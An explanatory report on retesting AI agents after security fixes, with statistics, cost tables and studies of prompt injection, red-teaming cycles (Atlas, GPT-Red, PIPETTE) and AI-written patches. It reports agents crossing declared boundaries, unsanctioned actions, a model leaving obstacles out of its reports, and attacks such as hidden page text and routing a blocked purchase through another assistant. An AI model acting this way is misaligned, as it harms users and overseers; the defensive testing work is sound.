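An agent can be more likely to overstep its limits when it has no way to finish its task within them. Gray Swan gave Reflection's Beam model a hacking exercise with a declared boundary. Beam stayed inside the boundary in all five runs when it could solve the exercise there, but crossed it in four of five when the only solution lay outside. Five runs in each case are very few, but they suggest a test for the email assistant. A tester could ask it to pay an invoice that its permissions don't cover and see whether it reports the problem or looks for a way around the limit.

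### Changes that look small

A new connector can change the risk more than a new model can. Suppose outsiders can get text to the email assistant through three sources (emails, attachments and calendar invitations), and the assistant can take two actions that could do harm (making payments and sending mail). Hostile text then has six possible routes from a source to a harmful action. A file-storage connector that reads shared files and can also share files with others adds a fourth source and a third action. This doubles the number of routes to twelve, and the launch test covered only the original six.

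How an agent uses a tool also affects the risk. In the arena, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it called tools directly and 16.2% when it operated a computer through the screen. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 0.6% and 1.1%. The scenarios also differed, so they may account for some of the gap. Still, the email assistant's old attack success rate may not hold if it starts paying invoices through the bank's website instead of a payment tool.

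An agent that gets new access also needs instructions on how to use it. In one of AISI's tests, agents had live internet access to download tools. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told them what else they could and could not do with it. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and AISI says the missing instructions may have contributed.

Wider permissions can increase the loss from an attack without changing the attack success rate. If the deployer raises the limit for a single payment from $2,000 to $20,000, the same malicious emails still work, so repeating the launch test would give the same result. But each successful attack could now cost ten times as much.

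Editing an agent's instructions can change the attack success rate even when the model, tools and permissions stay the same. Reflection measured this by adding a short policy to its harness that tells the model to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions they contain. It then ran the same fixed attack against every model with and without the policy, using 949 simulated tasks for each setting.

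| Model | Successful attacks without the policy | Successful attacks with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Read from right to left, the table shows the effect of deleting one paragraph from the email assistant's instructions. An engineer might delete it to save tokens, because the assistant works just as well without it. The fixed attack would then succeed about 36 times as often if the assistant ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the deletion would make no difference to this attack on V4.1 Flash.

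The policy probably helps much less against adaptive attacks, which broke similar defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. Reflection limits its claim to one fixed attack. OpenAI's test of a confirmation policy is better evidence of how an instruction affects an agent when nobody is attacking. Without the confirmation policy, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with an unauthorised transaction was about five times as high.

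A model's settings can have a similar effect. When the arena's organisers reran their collected attacks against Kimi K2, 30% succeeded when the model reasoned at length before answering and 35% when it did not. A deployer might switch off this reasoning to save money without considering the effect on security.

The supplier can also change the model without the deployer doing anything. OpenAI notes in its card for Astra that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. A model's launch figure may therefore no longer describe the model customers use under the same name.

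The size of the effect depends on the versions involved. A supplier that moved customers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash would remove a serious weakness, at least to the one fixed attack. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out obstacles it met more often than GPT-6 Astra does when it describes its work, so after that upgrade the email assistant may be less likely to mention a failed payment in its closing message.

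A supplier sometimes uses more than one model under a single name. According to Help Net Security, when the safety filters of Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic returns an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. If the email assistant ran on Fable, an attacker might trigger the switch with the right technical wording in an email, and would then be attacking a model the deployer had never tested. To detect a switch, testers need the harness to record which model produced each answer, if the supplier provides that information.

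## How is a fix tested again?

Suppose a tester finds a hostile email that makes the email assistant pay an unknown account, and an engineer changes the assistant to prevent it. The tester sends the email again, and the assistant doesn't pay. The change may have worked, but the attack may also have failed by luck, or the assistant may have stopped paying anyone. The tester therefore has to send the email repeatedly to rule out luck, check that the assistant still makes legitimate payments, and then try slightly different versions of the attack.

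The table shows the steps for one weakness, with illustrative amounts of work, in a case where the test environment from the launch test still works. The costs are based on the earlier prices of 50 cents for an attack run, 40 cents for an ordinary run and $100 for an hour of expert work.

| Step | Work | Cost | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the attack | 20 runs on the old version, 1 hour | $110 | The attack is real and works about this often |
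| Apply the fix | Depends on the fix | Not included | Nothing yet |
| Replay the attack | 300 runs, half an hour | $200 | This exact text now works less than 1% of the time |
| Try variants | 30 variants with 10 runs each, 4 hours | $550 | The fix covers more than one wording |
| Let an informed attacker adapt | 400 runs, 16 hours | $1,800 | A skilled person who knew the fix found no way around it in two days |
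| Repeat ordinary tasks | 700 runs on each version, 3 hours | $860 | The assistant still does its job |
| Store a regression test | 1 hour | $100 | The deployer can check later versions for the same fault |

The retest costs $3,620. The informed attacker accounts for half of that, and replaying the original attack for about 6%. The cheap steps should come first, so that a bad fix fails before the deployer pays for the expensive ones.

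### Reproducing the attack

The tester first runs the attack on the old version. If it no longer works there, its failure on the new version doesn't show that the fix worked. ODSC's *AI-Assisted Patching Lessons From Google’s Project Fortify* gives the same advice for ordinary software, which is to run the test that exposes the flaw first on the deployed version and then on the proposed fix.

To reproduce an attack, a tester needs the text of the email, the other emails in the mailbox, the assistant's notes, its instructions and the model version. Feng and colleagues record the commands that set up each test case and replay them word for word before every run, so that each run starts from the same state.

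Even then, a recorded attack may fail. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the arena's attacks, up to half of those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model failed against the same model. An attack replayed once after a fix could therefore easily fail even if the fix had done nothing.

This is partly because of how attacks get into such a collection. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Every attack in the collection had therefore succeeded at least once, but some had succeeded only by chance.

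An average rerun rate can also hide large differences between attacks. Suppose nine out of ten hostile texts each work 10% of the time and the tenth works 90% of the time. On average, half of the texts that succeed on the first attempt are then weak and half are strong, so together they succeed again 50% of the time. The organisers judged each attack only once per model, so we can't tell from their results which attacks are reliable. They name this as a limitation and would prefer repeated runs.

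A deployer with one attack to fix can afford to repeat it. If the hostile email succeeds in ten of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 27% to 73%. If it succeeds in only one, the interval is about 0.1% to 25%, and the tester needs more runs before planning the rest of the retest.

The engineer should then make one change at a time. If she adds an instruction and switches to a new model on the same day, and the replayed attack fails, she can't tell which change stopped it, and a colleague may later undo the one that mattered.

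### How many clean replays are enough?

Even if a fix changes nothing, an attack with success rate *p* will fail in all of *n* independent replays with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that worked half the time would still fail five times in a row about 3% of the time. If it worked only 5% of the time, it would take 59 replays to bring the probability that all of them fail below 5%.

| Success rate before the fix | Clean replays needed for 95% confidence that something changed | Cost at 50 cents a run |
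|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $2.50 |
| 20% | 14 | $7 |
| 10% | 29 | $14.50 |
| 5% | 59 | $29.50 |
| 1% | 299 | $149.50 |

A cautious tester uses the low end of the estimated range for an attack's success rate. If the attack succeeded in ten of 20 runs, she would plan for a rate of 27% instead of 50% and require ten clean replays instead of five.

These numbers only show that the fix had some effect. A fix that cuts the success rate from 50% to 5% leaves a dangerous attack in place, yet it would pass five replays 77% of the time. To make a claim about the rate that remains, the tester looks for the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. She sets (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*. For small *p*, the answer is close to

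3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no success in 300 runs, she can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%.

An attack success rate of 1% may still be too high. If an attacker sent the same email to all 5,000 customers, about 50 wrong payments would result, costing $100,000 at $2,000 each. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 runs in which the attack never succeeds, which cost $1,500.

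A single success among the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. She then needs about 475 runs in total, with no further success, to claim a rate below 1%. She can't keep discarding series and starting again until one comes out clean. If the true rate is 1%, a series of 300 is clean about 5% of the time, so someone who tries ten series has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean series to show the customer.

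The rule also assumes independent runs. If the harness stores an answer and reuses it for the same email, 300 replays count as only one run. A setting that makes the model choose its most likely words every time has nearly the same effect, so the tester should use the settings that customers use. The tester also needs to do the usual reset of the assistant's notes between runs, because an assistant that has written "this email is a scam" in its notes will resist the next 299 copies.

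Mixing several attacks in one series weakens the claim about each one. Suppose a tester replays 20 hostile emails 15 times each and none succeeds. The 1% upper bound on the success rate then applies only to the average over all 20 emails. One of them could still work 10% of the time, since an email with that success rate would fail all 15 times in about 21% of such tests.

However many runs she pays for, the bound covers only the texts she replayed.

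### Changing the attack

Testers then send the assistant emails that ask for the same payment in other ways. Some variants only change the wording, the language or the supplier's name. Others change the structure, for example by moving the instruction to an attachment or splitting it between two emails.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the arena's attacks into 27 strategies. The three that did best in the reruns each succeeded about 30% of the time: giving the model the exact tool request to make, imitating the markers that separate the parts of its input, and inventing earlier messages from the user and the assistant. The strategies that worked well on tool-using agents were mostly different from those that worked on coding agents, which suggests that the email assistant's tester should start with attacks on agents like hers.

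An engineer who sees all 30 variants while she works on the fix may end up with one that works only for those 30. The tester can give her 20 and save the other ten for the retest.

Thirty variants with ten runs each make 300 runs, but if each variant either always works or never does, the repeats add no information and the tester has only 30 observations. The upper bound on the share of similar variants that work is then about 10%, not 1%.

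Attacks that take several messages are harder to replay because the agent may answer the first message differently after the fix, so that the recorded second message no longer fits. Feng and colleagues point out that a preset procedure fails once the agent departs from the expected path. They use a controlling model that pursues the same goal but chooses each message after reading the agent's last reply.

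Finally, an attacker who has read the fix tries to get around it. Adaptive attackers beat most of the published defences in Nasr and colleagues' study, so a fix that has survived only a preset list of attack variants has not been tested against a serious attacker. The report on this step should state how long the attacker had, how many runs they made and what they could access. Readers can judge the strength of the test from a result such as "no bypass in 16 hours with full access to the instructions", but not from the word "fixed" alone.

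### The LiteLLM patch

LiteLLM is open-source software that companies place between their own programs and the models they rent. It holds the access keys for those models, so it is a valuable target. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a flaw in the function for trying out a new tool connection. Anyone with a valid key, however limited their rights, could send a complete configuration that included a command to start a program, and LiteLLM ran the command on its own server.

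Version 1.83.7 restricted the function to administrators. According to Help Net Security, researchers at Horizon3.ai had also found that attackers needed no key if they exploited a separate flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses. The new version therefore also updated Starlette. Replaying the attack with an ordinary user's key would have tested the new restriction but not the Starlette flaw.

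Later in 2026, TrendAI researchers examined a LiteLLM patch for a vulnerability they had reported and bypassed it in less than a second, according to the Swedish news site Elektroniktidningen. The version history showed that AI had helped write the patch. TrendAI's explanation is that language models tend to start from common, well-documented fixes for a type of flaw, so a patch can block one attack without removing the underlying weakness.

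Elektroniktidningen identifies the same flaw, CVE-2026-42271, but doesn't give the patch's version or explain how TrendAI bypassed it. LiteLLM (2026) credits Ox Security, not TrendAI, with reporting the flaw it fixed in April. TrendAI may therefore have bypassed a different patch from the one in version 1.83.7.

LiteLLM's description of the April fix shows how a repair can be narrower than it looks. The software now starts a tool connection only if the program's name is on a list of permitted programs, which includes Python. But Python runs whatever code it receives, so the list offers little protection unless something also checks what Python is told to do. The fix therefore relies mainly on the restriction to administrators.

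A good patch also protects only the systems that have it. TrendAI found 4,459 LiteLLM installations open to the internet, and 65% of them, about 2,900, ran a version older than the patch. Even the original attack might still work on those. The deployer updates the email assistant centrally, but the tester should still replay the attack once on the live system through her own account, in case the update never reached it.

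One bypassed patch can't show whether AI writes worse patches than people do. A patch can also close a real hole while another stays open. *Race Against The Patch* (2026), by the security research firm STAR Labs, describes how the firm's team had to build four complete attacks on LiteLLM, one after another, while preparing for a hacking contest, because LiteLLM kept changing.

### How often do AI-written patches fail?

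The password manager company 1Password measured this on a larger scale. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 write 6,080 patches for six complex vulnerabilities from spring 2026, in software such as the Linux kernel and Google Chrome, according to HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26% of the patches removed the vulnerability without introducing new security problems or unwanted changes to the program.

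TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that almost half of the patches (49.3%) left at least one known way to exploit the flaw. Another 20.1% closed the flaw but changed how the application behaved. About a third of the patches that closed the flaw, whether or not they changed behaviour, were fragile. SecurityBrief UK explains that fragile patches often blocked a specific malicious input but left the cause of the flaw in the code.

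HeadTopics reports that the models tended to close only the route to the flaw that the supplied test used, and to miss a neighbouring one. They also followed bad advice. The share of clean patches fell from 24.7% with no guidance on how to fix the flaw to 7.4% with a plausible but wrong suggestion.

According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, replaying the known attack gives the same result for a fragile patch and a solid one, so a person has to read the change to see whether it acts on the cause or on the input. If a patch filters out certain characters, for instance, the reviewer asks what happens when an attacker encodes them differently.

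An expert's review costs much more than the patch. SecurityBrief UK reports that attempting and validating a patch costs an average of $2.11 in model calls with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a success rate of 26%, a clean patch takes about four attempts, or $8 to $11. If an expert spends half an hour reviewing each attempt, the reviews add about $190.

Earlier tests produced much better scores. In *BountyBench* (2025), the best agent repaired 90% of the flaws within three attempts. For each flaw, *BountyBench* supplied an attack, a patch and a set of conditions that must stay true, and it checked the results automatically. The flaws and models differ from 1Password's, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. A check built around one attack per flaw may also accept fragile patches that would fail a search for other ways to exploit the flaw.

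These studies are about program code. An instruction to a model is even easier to write too narrowly. For example, "ignore requests to change bank details" does not cover requests that avoid those words.

### Which fixes can a tester check exactly?

The tester's task depends on where the engineer made the change.

| Fix | Example for the email assistant | How to check it | What a clean result leaves open |
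|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tell the model to ignore payment requests in emails | Replays and variants | Wordings nobody tried |
| Filter | Let a separate model screen incoming mail | Send hostile and honest emails through the filter alone | Hostile emails unlike those in the sample |
| Retraining | The supplier trains the model to resist the attack | Replays, variants and all the ordinary tasks | Untried wordings, and changes in unrelated behaviour |
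| Removed permission | Refuse payments to accounts that are not on a list | Send forbidden payment requests straight to the harness | Other ways to do the same harm |
| Code change | Correct the code that reads the approved list | Read the change and test unusual inputs | Other routes to the same fault |

If the fix removed a permission, the tester can check it without running the model, because the harness's refusal depends only on the request. She reads the code that compares the account number with the list of approved accounts, then sends a few requests directly to the harness: one with an approved account, one with an unapproved account, one with an empty field and one with an approved number containing extra spaces. If the code is correct, no email can cause a payment to an unapproved account, so she would learn nothing more from 300 replays.

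A retrained model has no such line of code to read. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and retraining changes many of them at once. An engineer currently can't read those numbers and conclude that no email will mislead the model, so she has to test it with emails, and there are far too many to try them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible texts of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but a sample of 300 is still a tiny fraction of those that make sense. Retraining can also affect tasks that have nothing to do with the attack, so the tester has to repeat the tests for those as well.

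Testing a change to instructions or filters is more like testing a retrained model. A filter costs less to test than the whole assistant, because each email takes one short model call instead of a run with several steps. The tester can send it thousands of hostile and honest emails, but the results still only estimate how often it misses hostile emails or blocks honest ones.

Even an exact check covers only the rule it tests. The list of approved payees doesn't stop an attacker who persuades the owner to add a false account to it, or one who gets the assistant to send the company's contracts to a stranger. The engineer also has to remove the permission itself. If she only deletes the payment tool from the description the model reads, the harness may still carry out a payment request. An attacker can put the exact request in an email, which was one of the most successful strategies in the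 arena's reruns.

### When the grader is wrong

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that the grader notices every success. If it notices only a share *s*, the bound becomes

3 / (*s* × *n*).

If the grader catches 90% of successful attacks, 300 clean runs support a claim that the attack success rate is below about 1.1%. To get that limit below 1%, the tester needs 334 clean runs, or 600 if the grader catches only half of successful attacks.

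A fix can also make a grader less accurate. A grader that looks for the sentence "I have paid the invoice" works on the old version but fails if the new instructions make the assistant write shorter messages. The arena's requirement that the agent conceal the attack would cause a similar problem. In most scenarios, another model checked the agent's reply for this. The pass mark was 7 out of 10, which the organisers had not tuned on the competition's data. If a fix made the email assistant report its actions more honestly, more attacks would fail that check even though the same amount of money left the account.

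Checking the action itself avoids this problem. Feng and colleagues use a script that inspects the tool calls and the final state of the environment. A language model writes the script once, and the framework reuses it unchanged. This makes the verdicts consistent but not necessarily right, because a mistake in the script gives the same wrong verdict in all 300 runs.

A simple precaution is to test the old version in the same batch as the fixed one. If the hostile email worked half the time before the fix, 20 runs on the old version should produce about ten successful attacks. If the grader reports none, either it has stopped detecting them or the email never reached the model.

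### When the fix stops useful work

When retesting a fix, the deployer has to measure how well the assistant does its ordinary work as well as how often attacks succeed. If the fix made the assistant refuse every payment, its attack success rate would be zero, which is a perfect score on a retest that measures only attacks.

Feng and colleagues build a harmless version of each test case to check that the agent can still do the task. For the email assistant, this is the Friday invoice run without the white-on-white line. The tester should also add legitimate emails that resemble the attack, because a fix is most likely to block those. For example, a real supplier sometimes changes banks, and the assistant should then ask the owner. If the fix makes it silently skip the invoice instead, the fix has created a new problem.

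In software, developers can look for such changes by running two versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, which is called differential testing. Meta (2025) uses it to check AI-written patches in its AutoPatchBench test set, along with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. The email assistant's tester can run the old and new versions on the same honest emails and compare the resulting bank ledgers and outgoing mail. Some differences will be due to chance, so she has to compare rates over many runs instead of single runs.

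Small losses take many runs to detect. Suppose the assistant completes 90% of its tasks before the fix and 85% after it. With 100 independent runs on each version, chance alone would often produce a difference of about five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 680 runs on each version, which the table at the start of this section rounds to 700. If she still has recent results for the old version, she can skip the runs on that version, which are half the total.

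The loss can be larger than the harm the fix prevents. Suppose each of the 5,000 customers pays five invoices a week, and the fix makes the assistant refuse 2% of them. Owners must then pay 500 invoices a week by hand. If each takes five minutes and the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, this costs customers about $65,000 a year. If there are five successful attacks a year at $2,000 each, as estimated earlier, the fix could prevent at most $10,000 in losses a year.

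Some fixes disable functions on purpose. LiteLLM warns users that existing tool connections will no longer start if their program isn't on the permitted list, and that only administrators can now test connections. It also explains how to add a program to the list. Customers can plan for a restriction they know about, so the deployer should decide before the retest which refusals it intends and count only the others as failures.

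### Keeping the attack as a regression test

After the fix passes, the tester saves the attack with its starting state, a few variants, the honest email that resembles it and the script that checks the ledger. Running the attack five times on each later version costs $2.50 per version. If an attack that originally worked half the time starts working that often again, five runs have a 97% chance of catching it.

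The pass mark should depend on the kind of fix. If the fix is code in the harness that refuses payments to unlisted accounts, one such payment means somebody has broken the code, and the deployer should stop the release. If the fix is an instruction or a retrained model, the attack may have occasionally succeeded all along. Suppose the deployer has stored 40 attacks, runs each five times and accepts that each still succeeds in 0.5% of runs. At least one of the 200 runs will then succeed in about 63% of releases, even if nothing has become worse. If the deployer stopped each of those releases, the engineers would soon learn to ignore the test. It would be better to run the successful attack 300 more times, for $150, and stop the release if its success rate has risen.

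## How often should an agent be tested again, and does the repetition pay?

A deployer should test an agent again whenever someone changes it or publishes an attack that might work on it. Scheduled tests a few times a year can then catch some of the problems those tests missed. Repeated testing is worthwhile as long as each round uses attacks that differ from the earlier ones. Testing with thousands of new copies of a known attack may not make the agent any safer.

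### The Atlas cycle

OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company repeatedly attacks and repairs this agent:

1. An attacker model writes a hostile text, such as an email. OpenAI trained this model by reinforcement learning.
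2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent as though it had come across the text, and returns the agent's written reasoning and all its actions. The attacker model revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist.
4. Engineers use the records of the attacks to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input and other safeguards around the model.

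In one example, the attacker model planted an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

Some of these attacks take tens or even hundreds of steps, and it is clear only at the end whether they have worked. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle such late feedback. The attacker model also receives the agent's reasoning, which provides more information than a pass or a fail. OpenAI doesn't disclose this reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over real ones. The cycle also includes techniques that the company has seen real attackers use.

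The December 2025 update came out of one such round. After the attacker model found a new class of attacks, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. But the post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works. It also leaves out the costs and how long a round takes.

The email assistant's deployer rents its model, so it can't copy the third step. It can copy the others by using a rented model as the attacker and the test copy of the assistant as the simulator, though it may not be able to see the target model's reasoning. Its cycle ends with changes to the harness, such as a narrower payment tool.

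### Later figures from OpenAI

OpenAI published figures for a later form of the cycle in July 2026, but they cover its GPT models, not Atlas. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and a defender earned one when it resisted the attack and finished its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to look for new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

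| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Recorded attacks by people in the 2025 arena | None, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1%, compared with 94.8% against GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red making new attacks in a copy of the arena | Under 4% |
| Strong attacks and whole scenarios kept out of training | From 11% to almost half, depending on the set |

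The successful attacks in the last row suggest that OpenAI's defenses were still incomplete, although some of those successes are grading errors or ambiguous cases. A tester who only replayed the old human attacks would conclude that the defenses were complete.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that a newer model had one-sixth as many failures on the company's hardest test of direct attacks as its best production model had four months earlier. OpenAI also reports no loss in the newer model's ordinary abilities. These results are encouraging, but successive models differ in many ways, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of repeated testing.

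Wallace and colleagues isolated this effect better in a smaller experiment with direct attacks. They trained one defender against an attacker that kept learning, and others against attackers that stayed the same. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Early versions of that attacker were poor, and later ones were generally better at breaking every version of the defender. This is the most direct evidence here that repeated testing helps, provided the attacker improves between rounds. It also suggests that a deployer who keeps using last year's attack program will overestimate how safe its agent has become.

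Repetition on this scale is expensive. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues don't give a dollar figure, so outsiders can't work out what OpenAI paid for each attack it prevented.

The cycle has not stopped outside researchers from attacking Atlas successfully. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes one of Zenity's attacks on AI browsers, in which a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page made the agent open the user's WhatsApp session and send a message to every contact. The text got past filters that caught only English-language threats, presumably because it was in another language. It also included a claim that the agent was in a test environment with invented users.

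Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, within weeks of the December update. Gulf News doesn't say which version of Atlas the researchers attacked, so the case can't show that the update failed. OpenAI says it strengthened Atlas again earlier in 2026, and Zenity considered Atlas's protections the most robust of the products it tested.

In a second experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete it, and Rufus did. A simulator that contains only OpenAI's agent can't reproduce this failure, however many times OpenAI repeats the test cycle.

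### When more findings bring less safety

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attack program that finds more weaknesses gives the developer better material for repairs, as such cycles assume. It ran two published programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, RL-Hammer broke 33% of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful attacks, while PISmith broke 69% and collected 7,132.

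He and colleagues then trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked it in 40 new cases. They used three attacks that were not used in training, two of which could revise their text up to about 250 times per case. For each copy, they took the result of the most successful attack. They repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model imitates its own actions from runs without an attack. The table also includes PIPETTE-Red, an attack program they built.

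| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 hijacked | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four rows, but the gap is wide only in the first, at 11 cases to 19. If the 40 cases were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. In the other rows, the two published programs differ by one or two cases. The cases were also unusually hard. According to Help Net Security, the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so 19 in 40 is far above the rate to expect in ordinary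 use.

The result therefore suggests that a larger collection of attacks doesn't always improve protection, but it is weaker evidence that a larger collection does harm. PIPETTE-Red's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it gave the best protection in every row.

According to the researchers, an attack program that has found one working trick keeps using it because each success earns a reward. RL-Hammer and PISmith are both designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed that their program could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the results therefore learns from thousands of texts that use only a few tricks.

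To check this, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each successful attack diverts the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished or presenting the attacker's request as an item on the agent's to-do list. They measured how well each program's list explained attacks from another source, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60.

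Their remedy adds a reward for new techniques:

*r* = *s* × (1 − *E*).

Here *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the extent to which known techniques explain it. A successful attack that rewords an old trick, with *E* = 0.9, scores 0.1, while one with *E* = 0.2 scores 0.8. PIPETTE-Red regularly rebuilds its list of known techniques, so a new trick soon stops counting as new.

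The other half of the remedy changes the training. The model learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The researchers also give it feedback on each word by comparing how likely the word would be if the model had been told to ignore the attack with how likely it would be if the model had been told to obey. With only a single score at the end of a run, an agent that obeyed the attacker would get the same score as one that became suspicious and stopped working.

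Crude training can make an agent much less useful. The Llama model completed 40% of its ordinary tasks before training, but only 15% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. After training with the complete PIPETTE method, it completed 41%. With the same method, Qwen3-4B went from 62% to 65%, and its running time per task changed by less than a second.

He and colleagues also tested the complete method against the two attacks that revise their text, tree search and genetic search, again in 40 cases.

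| Model | Tree search, before and after PIPETTE | Genetic search, before and after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 hijacked, then 0 | 7 hijacked, then 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16, then 1 | 28, then 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20, then 2 | 37, then 4 |

These are large improvements, but even no successes in 40 cases is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. The attacks came from a model with four billion parameters, and a stronger attacker might do better. All the target models are small compared with those most commercial agents use. The researchers haven't compared their measure of techniques with human judgements, and they don't claim that a lack of variety alone caused the difference between the collections.

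PIPETTE ran only one round of attack and repair, so it can't show whether a second would have been worthwhile. The researchers acknowledge that one round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the repaired model. They also expect that if hardly any attacks succeed in a second round, the attack program will have little to learn from.

Wallace and colleagues saw the same narrowing at OpenAI. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on one kind of attack, and they solved this by training it against many defenders with different weaknesses. The explanation is more credible because two groups saw the narrowing independently, though the 40 cases alone would not be enough to establish it.

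A deployer that buys a repeat test can apply this without training anything, by asking how many techniques the successful attacks used and how many of those had not appeared in the previous round.

### Testing by calendar

The simplest schedule is a full test every *T* weeks. If weaknesses appear at random times and the test always finds them, each stays open for *T*/2 weeks on average. The yearly cost is then

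52*C*/*T* + *k* × *ℓ* × *T*/2,

where *C* is the cost of one test, *k* the number of new weaknesses a year and *ℓ* the weekly loss from an open one. The first part falls as the interval grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(104*C* / (*k* × *ℓ*)).

Repeating the email assistant's launch test costs $7,500. Suppose two new weaknesses appear each year, and each lets documents leak unnoticed, costing customers $1,900 a week.

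| Interval | Cost of tests in a year | Expected loss in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | $7,500 | $98,800 | $106,300 |
| 26 weeks | $15,000 | $49,400 | $64,400 |
| 13 weeks | $30,000 | $24,700 | $54,700 |
| 4 weeks | $97,500 | $7,600 | $105,100 |

The best interval is about 14 weeks. It changes more slowly than the inputs because of the square root. If an open weakness cost only $190 a week, the best interval would be about 45 weeks.

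If each test finds only half of the open weaknesses, they stay open longer and the best interval between tests shrinks to about eight weeks. This holds only if each test has a new chance of finding what the last one missed. Repeating the same attacks on the same agent provides almost no such chance, so the deployer would pay for more tests without reducing the time that weaknesses stay open.

Testing on a fixed schedule covers changes nobody noticed, because it doesn't require knowing what has happened since the last test. But an agent that changes the day after a test may go untested for three months.

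### Testing by change and by news

Testing before each change goes live can stop a weakness from reaching customers, but agents change often. A deployer that makes 12 changes a year and repeats the full test for each pays $90,000, more than the combined cost of quarterly tests and the losses expected with quarterly testing. The deployer therefore has to match the size of each test to the size of the change.

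The email assistant's deployer can choose from roughly three sizes of test. A quick regression run of 40 stored attacks, five times each, costs $100. A wider automated test with 1,000 runs costs about $1,330, including the time to read the flagged ones. Repeating the launch test, which uses expert red teaming, costs $7,500.

| What happened | Quick regression run | Wider automated test | Expert red teaming | What the advice rests on |
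|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Always | Always, including ordinary tasks | If the agent has powerful tools that the new model can use better | Measured differences between models; the last step is a judgement |
| New tool | Always | Always, for each new route from outside text to a harmful action | If the tool can pay, send, delete or run code | Mostly judgement |
| Wider permission | Always, though the result may not change | If the permission opens a new route | If the possible loss rises sharply | Arithmetic: each success does more harm |
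| Edited instruction | Always | If the text concerns security or approvals | Rarely | Reflection's test with one fixed attack |
| New published attack | After adding the attack to the stored set | With versions adapted to the agent | If an adapted version works and the fix isn't obvious | Experiments in which adapted attacks beat defences that had stopped fixed ones |

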